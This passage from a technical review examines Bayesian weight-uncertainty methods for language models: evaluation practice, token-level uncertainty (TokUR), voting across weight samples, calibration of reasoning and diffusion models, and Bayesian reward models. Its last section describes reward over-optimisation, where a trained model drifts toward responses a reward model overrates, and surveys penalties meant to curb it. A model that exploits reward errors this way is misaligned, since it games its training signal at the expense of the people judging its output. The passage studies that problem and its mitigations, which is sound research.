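3. Fit a temperature for every method, including the Bayesian ones. For a predictive average, apply it to the averaged probabilities. T must be free to fall below 1, because some posteriors are too wide. If the difference between two methods then disappears, it was only a difference in overall confidence. An ECE larger than the error rate is a sure sign that this step is missing, since it means the model is underconfident and a temperature could have helped. The constant-confidence score belongs in the same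 table, with the constant taken from held-out accuracy.

4. Run the pretrained model first, and include tasks on which fine-tuning clearly improves it. When ordinary fine-tuning moves accuracy by less than a point, as on ARC-Challenge with Qwen3 8B, the test mostly measures how well each method preserves what the model already knew. A jump in accuracy can mislead too. On Circuit Logic, the pretrained model scored 38.7% on questions with two answers, which is below chance, so part of its improvement was probably just learning how to answer.

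5. Test on changed data without retuning anything. The changes should include some that the pretrained model can't handle from general knowledge, such as a new format or damaged images. If a paper reports calibration only on questions from the dataset that set the width of the posterior, there is no telling whether the uncertainty responds to anything unfamiliar.

6. Repeat the training with several seeds, and separately estimate the error from the choice of test questions, for example by resampling them. Four seeds on the same 100 questions don't make it a bigger test. In the changed-subject results of Yang and colleagues, every Laplace figure has a standard deviation of exactly zero, which suggests a single run, while the point estimate's accuracy on computer science varied by 3.2 points. Laplace's apparent gain of 3 points there could easily be luck.

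7. Report accuracy and AUROC beside ECE and NLL. The three main studies here, by Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Samplawski and colleagues, don't use AUROC to compare the methods. On two-option questions it is the one measure of confidence that a temperature can't improve, so it shows most directly whether a posterior has found the doubtful answers. Without it, a useless model can look excellent. On Winogrande-small with Qwen3 0.6B, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6 points, against 40.1 for the point estimate. It was right 50.1% of the time, and had learned only to say that it was guessing.

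## Using weight uncertainty for generated text and reward models

When an answer is a single token, the software only has to average that token's probability over draws of the weights. A written solution to a mathematics problem, however, may be 300 tokens long. Each token has its own uncertainty, many of the choices affect only the wording, and it is not obvious how many tokens one draw of the weights should cover.

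### One draw per text or one per token

Bayes' rule treats the weights as unknown but fixed, so the same setting θ should produce the whole text y:

p(y | x) = E_θ[Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, θ)]

The alternative is to draw new weights for every token and multiply the averages:

p(y | x) = Πₜ E_θ[p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, θ)]

Suppose two settings of the weights are equally probable. One gives token A a probability of 0.9 at each of two steps, and the other gives it 0.1. Redrawing the weights at each step gives the sequence AA a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Keeping one draw for both steps gives it a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, because an A at the first step is evidence for the setting that favors A, which makes another A more likely.

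Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, redraw the weights at every token. They say that keeping one draw for the whole text is incompatible with generating one token at a time. That claim is too strong, because software can run several fixed draws side by side and weight each by the probability it has given to the text so far. But one draw soon dominates. If two draws differ by 0.02 in average log-probability per token, one has about 400 times the weight of the other after 300 tokens. It is easier to generate several whole texts, each with a different draw, and compare them.

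### Splitting the entropy of a token

At each position, the total uncertainty is the entropy H of the averaged prediction. It splits into two parts:

H(E_θ[p(yₜ | θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(yₜ | θ))] + I(yₜ; θ)

All the probabilities here also depend on the question and the earlier tokens. The first part is the entropy under each weight setting, averaged over the settings. The second is the mutual information, the measure of ensemble disagreement described earlier. The table gives a worked example with two weight settings and three possible tokens.

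| Choice | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Total | Expected part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| "12" or "15" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| "12" or "15" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The total is nearly the same in each row, but only the last row shows strong disagreement about the number. Mutual information is therefore unaffected by some harmless variation in wording, though not all of it. If one setting preferred "so" and the other preferred "thus", the mutual information would be as high as in the last row, even if both then gave the same answer.

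Zhang and colleagues score a whole response by adding up the uncertainties of its tokens. They prove that this sum, averaged over the responses a model might generate, equals the uncertainty about the question. The proof doesn't show that a response with a higher sum is more likely to be wrong. It also assumes the responses come from the averaged predictions, but in their experiments the model generates them with its original weights.

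The sum's growth with length also depends on redrawing the weights. Ten tokens like those in the last row add up to a mutual information of 3.7. If the weights were held fixed throughout the text, two equally probable settings could contribute at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in total, because that is the full uncertainty about which of the two is in use.

### TokUR and the effect of length

TokUR needs no fine-tuning. It adds noise to the query and key matrices of an existing model:

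W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The columns of U′ are the eight strongest output directions of W₀, and the entries of ε are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. TokUR takes two draws per token. TFB, developed by several of the same researchers, uses noise of a similar shape but searches for its level on reference data, while TokUR uses the same level everywhere. TokUR's distribution can be called a posterior only loosely, because the training data influence it through W₀ alone.

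Zhang and colleagues tested TokUR on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model solved mathematics problems step by step from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (a harder mixture), and they measured how well the uncertainty score separated right solutions from wrong ones. In the main comparison, TokUR's total entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 on MATH500 with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 0.55 for the log-likelihood of the response.

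However, the comparison used the sum over tokens for TokUR and the average per token for log-likelihood. An appendix reports both the sum and the average, and also tests response length as a score, with shorter responses trusted more. The table gives AUROCs for the same 1B model.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Log-likelihood, summed | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
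| TokUR total entropy, summed | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.836 |
| TokUR mutual information, summed | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Entropy with the original weights, averaged | 0.571 | 0.712 | 0.561 |
| TokUR total entropy, averaged | 0.571 | 0.709 | 0.562 |
| TokUR mutual information, averaged | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |

Most of TokUR's apparent gain comes from solution length. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, and the model gets more of them wrong, so any score summed over tokens will look informative. TokUR gains about one point over summed log-likelihood, which needs no noise in the weights. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern on MATH500 (0.825 against 0.814).

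The averaged scores are a cleaner test of the noise's effect. Total entropy is no better with noisy weights than without. Mutual information beats entropy by about five points on the two harder sets but loses by five on GSM8K. This is weak evidence that disagreement between weight settings provides information that entropy doesn't, and an AUROC of 0.62 would not be much use for finding mistakes.

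The parts of the entropy do behave roughly as they should. When Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, the expected entropy rose and the mutual information hardly changed. They also give examples of uncertainty rising at the faulty step. In a problem about two delivery workers' pay, the 1B model wrote 7200 − 9600 instead of 9600 − 7200, and the uncertainty jumped there and at the minus sign in the final answer.

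Outside mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 3B. On HumanEval programming problems, TokUR's best version scored 0.632, about the same as the 0.636 of DeepConf, which uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The comparison with semantic entropy was not a fair test of that method, because they had the model check one response several times and measured the entropy of the checks. Semantic entropy normally compares several separate answers to the question.

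They also used the scores to choose between solutions. For each problem they sampled N solutions, kept the 10% with the best scores (now averaged per token), and took a vote among those. With N = 64 on MATH500, selecting by mutual information gave 35.4% accuracy for the 1B model, against 33.3% for log-likelihood, and 60.9% against 59.4% for the 8B model. The comparison leaves out the obvious baseline, an ordinary vote among all 64 solutions.

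Scoring solutions while the model is still writing them is harder. One test kept 16 partial solutions from the 1B model at a time, repeatedly dropping uncertain ones and copying confident ones. Accuracy was 28.9% when mutual information guided the selection, 26.3% with log-likelihood, and 25.2% with expected entropy.

### Voting across weight settings

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to the other outputs the model has written. With a similarity measure u, it picks

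ŷ = argmax_{y′} Σ_y u(y′, y)

where the sum runs over all the sampled outputs. If u is 1 for two solutions with the same final number and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote.

Voting over samples from a single weight setting fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose one setting gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a second setting gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, pooling equal numbers of samples from both gives shares of 50% and 40%, and a large enough vote will pick the right answer.

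Cong and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5 3B model trained by IVON, the variational optimiser described earlier. Each method generated 32 solutions per problem, keeping the weights fixed throughout each solution. The full-posterior method used four weight settings and generated eight solutions from each.

| Training and sampling | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved, of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
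| AdamW, 32 solutions | 66.87 | 882 |
| IVON mean, 32 solutions | 68.31 | 901 |
| IVON posterior, 4 × 8 solutions | 68.69 | 906 |

AdamW is a good baseline because it gets the same 32 votes. But 19 of the 24 extra problems solved come from using the mean weights alone, so they reflect better training rather than uncertainty at prediction time. Sampling different weights adds the other five, which chance could easily produce.

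Sampling weights from the posterior seems to help more as the number of solutions in the vote grows. Cong and colleagues used up to 512 solutions from 64 weight settings, and at that size accuracy rose by 3.7%, apparently relative to AdamW. One would expect this if solutions from a single weight setting keep repeating the same mistakes, so that adding more of them no longer changes the vote. Pruning the most uncertain weights first was essential to the result.

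Results on CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks, were mixed. The vote used CodeBERTScore, which measures how similar two programs are. On the same measure, the chosen programs' similarity to reference solutions was 87.9 for AdamW, 87.7 for the IVON posterior and 87.3 for the IVON mean. IVON matched the reference solutions' syntax slightly better.

Sampling the weights takes unusually little extra compute in this setting. An operator who already generates 32 solutions to a question can spread them over four weight samples, and only has to process the question four times instead of once.

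The same solutions could also give a measure of epistemic uncertainty that ignores wording. This would involve grouping them by final answer, or by meaning for free text, and calculating the mutual information between the answer and the weight setting. Eight solutions per setting are rather few for this. With two equally likely answers and four identical settings, chance differences alone would produce a mutual information of about 0.05, and more possible answers would raise that figure.

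### Calibration of chain-of-thought answers

Lin and colleagues used the largest models in these experiments, applying Bayesian-LoRA to mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 30B on MATH, a set of competition problems with written solutions. The 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion weights per token.

| Method | 14B: accuracy (%) | 14B: ECE | 14B: NLL | 30B: accuracy (%) | 30B: ECE | 30B: NLL |
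|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8 | 12.2 | 2.17 | 61.8 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9 | 10.7 | 1.96 | 61.7 | 8.9 | 1.02 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 47.2 | 8.4 | 1.21 | 60.4 | 7.2 | 0.99 |
| Laplace | 49.8 | 7.1 | 0.81 | 61.8 | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 51.1 | 5.8 | 0.51 | 61.9 | 6.3 | 0.72 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the best result in every column, and the methods rank in nearly the same order on both models. Temperature scaling does surprisingly badly, given how well it did on multiple-choice questions.

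The ECE and NLL columns are hard to interpret, though, because Lin and colleagues define both measures for questions with a fixed list of options, and a chain of thought has no such list. If the NLL is an average per token, 2.17 means the fine-tuned 14B model gave a typical token of the solution a probability of about 11%, which is strangely low for a model that had just trained on similar solutions.

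A smaller experiment suggests that the figures describe tokens rather than whole answers. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on 1983–2023 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on the 30 problems from 2024. The model solved 24 with either ordinary LoRA or Bayesian-LoRA, but Bayesian-LoRA lowered the NLL from 0.30 to 0.11 and the ECE from 11.3 points to 5.3. If the NLL measured whether answers were right, stating 80% confidence on every problem would give 0.50, and reaching 0.11 would require the model to pick out its six failures almost perfectly.

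If the ECE were computed over the 30 answers, the improvement would mean very little, because even a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 6 points on 30 problems with all of them in one bin. If it was computed over tokens, the result is statistically firmer, but it measures calibration on the next word. A model can be well calibrated on each word of a solution without giving a useful estimate of whether the solution is correct.

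These experiments are evidence that the Bayesian methods can be trained on models with 14 and 30 billion weights without losing much accuracy. They are much weaker evidence that these methods are the best way to find wrong solutions, because the experiments include neither majority voting nor semantic entropy.

### Deciding what a diffusion model writes first

A masked diffusion language model fills in a row of blanks over several steps. At each step it predicts every remaining blank at once and keeps only some of the predictions. The kept tokens become context for the remaining blanks, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Most decoders keep the tokens with the highest probability, which works badly if the model is overconfident.

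*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, from October 2026, uses a Laplace posterior around the model's released weights to choose the order. The method, BayesER, is meant for models such as LLaDA and Dream, which have 7 billion weights or more. It works as follows:

1. Add an adapter with B = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, and estimate the curvature from training data.
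2. Draw several settings of A and B.
3. At each step, run the model with every draw and average the predicted probabilities for each blank.
4. Count the blanks whose best token has an average probability above a threshold. Call this number K, or 1 if there are none.
5. Fill the K blanks with the lowest entropy, and return to step 3.

Because B starts at zero, a small change in A has no effect on the model's output. The data therefore provide no curvature for A, and its spread comes entirely from the prior. This makes the prior precision even more important here than in ordinary Laplace-LoRA.

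BayesER keeps the same draws for the entire text and averages their predictions equally at every step. It never gives more influence to the draws that better predicted the earlier tokens, so it falls between the two formulas for held and redrawn weights.

On code, mathematics, planning and molecule design, BayesER had lower calibration error for whole outputs than common decoders, including those that use a confidence threshold, and its accuracy was as good or better. A posterior fitted on one programming dataset also reduced the calibration error on another. At every step, BayesER runs the model once for each draw from the posterior, in addition to the ordinary run.

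The confidence in an output is the geometric mean of the probabilities its tokens had when the model kept them. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.74. This avoids penalising long outputs, but it need not equal the chance that the output is correct. If 200 tokens each had an independent 99% chance of being right, the geometric mean would be 0.99, but the chance of all being right would be 13%. A low ECE on this score is useful in practice, but it could depend on the length and difficulty of the outputs in the benchmark.

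### Reward models that know less about unusual answers

A reward model gives a response a number for how good it is. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, by fitting

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Developers then use the rewards r to train a language model, or they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-n sampling). Both methods search for high-reward responses, so they find responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. The reward model's errors are likely to be largest on responses unlike any in its training pairs, and a stronger search produces more of these.

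Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in 2022, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised harder against a smaller reward model, its scores kept rising, but the larger model's scores rose and then fell.

A weight posterior gives every reward a standard deviation σ as well as a mean r̂, so developers can select by

r̂ − kσ

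instead of r̂ alone. Suppose an ordinary response has r̂ = 2.0 and σ = 0.2, and a strange one has r̂ = 3.0 and σ = 1.5. With k = 1, the scores are 1.8 and 1.5, and the ordinary response wins. With k = 0.5, the strange one does. The choice of k therefore matters as much here as the width of the posterior did for calibration.

The penalty also corrects for error in the reward model. If true rewards vary across responses with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the expected true reward given a predicted reward r̂ is r̂/(1 + σ²). That is 1.92 for the ordinary response and 0.92 for the strange one. An exact posterior mean would already include this correction, but a Laplace approximation keeps the trained model's reward as its mean, so the correction has to come from an explicit penalty.

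There is a complication in that preference pairs determine only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. A posterior may therefore be very unsure of each response's reward and still be sure which is better. What matters is the variance of the difference,

Var(r(a) − r(b)) = Var r(a) + Var r(b) − 2 Cov(r(a), r(b))

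and a penalty based on each σ separately ignores the covariance.

Adam Yang, Maxime Robeyns and others applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). Penalising responses with uncertain rewards reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. The models were small, with at most about 1.4 billion weights, and a larger reward model again replaced human judges. Thomas Coste and others had already found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help in the same kind of test. Ensembles are simpler, and the main advantage of a Laplace approximation is that it needs only one trained reward model.

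Best-of-n sampling is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, because it only chooses among responses the language model could already write. Reinforcement learning changes the model, which can keep moving towards responses that the penalised reward still scores too highly. AdvPO, another method from 2024, was designed for reinforcement learning. It estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer features and compares each response with a reference response, which addresses the problem of differences. Its developers also reported less over-optimisation.

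A penalty of this kind does not help with errors that all the weight settings share. If the people who labelled the pairs tended to prefer longer responses, every setting that fits the data will reward length, and σ will be small where the reward is misleading. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and others found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. An adapter posterior is built on a single pretrained model, so it is likely to have the same weakness as the ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning.
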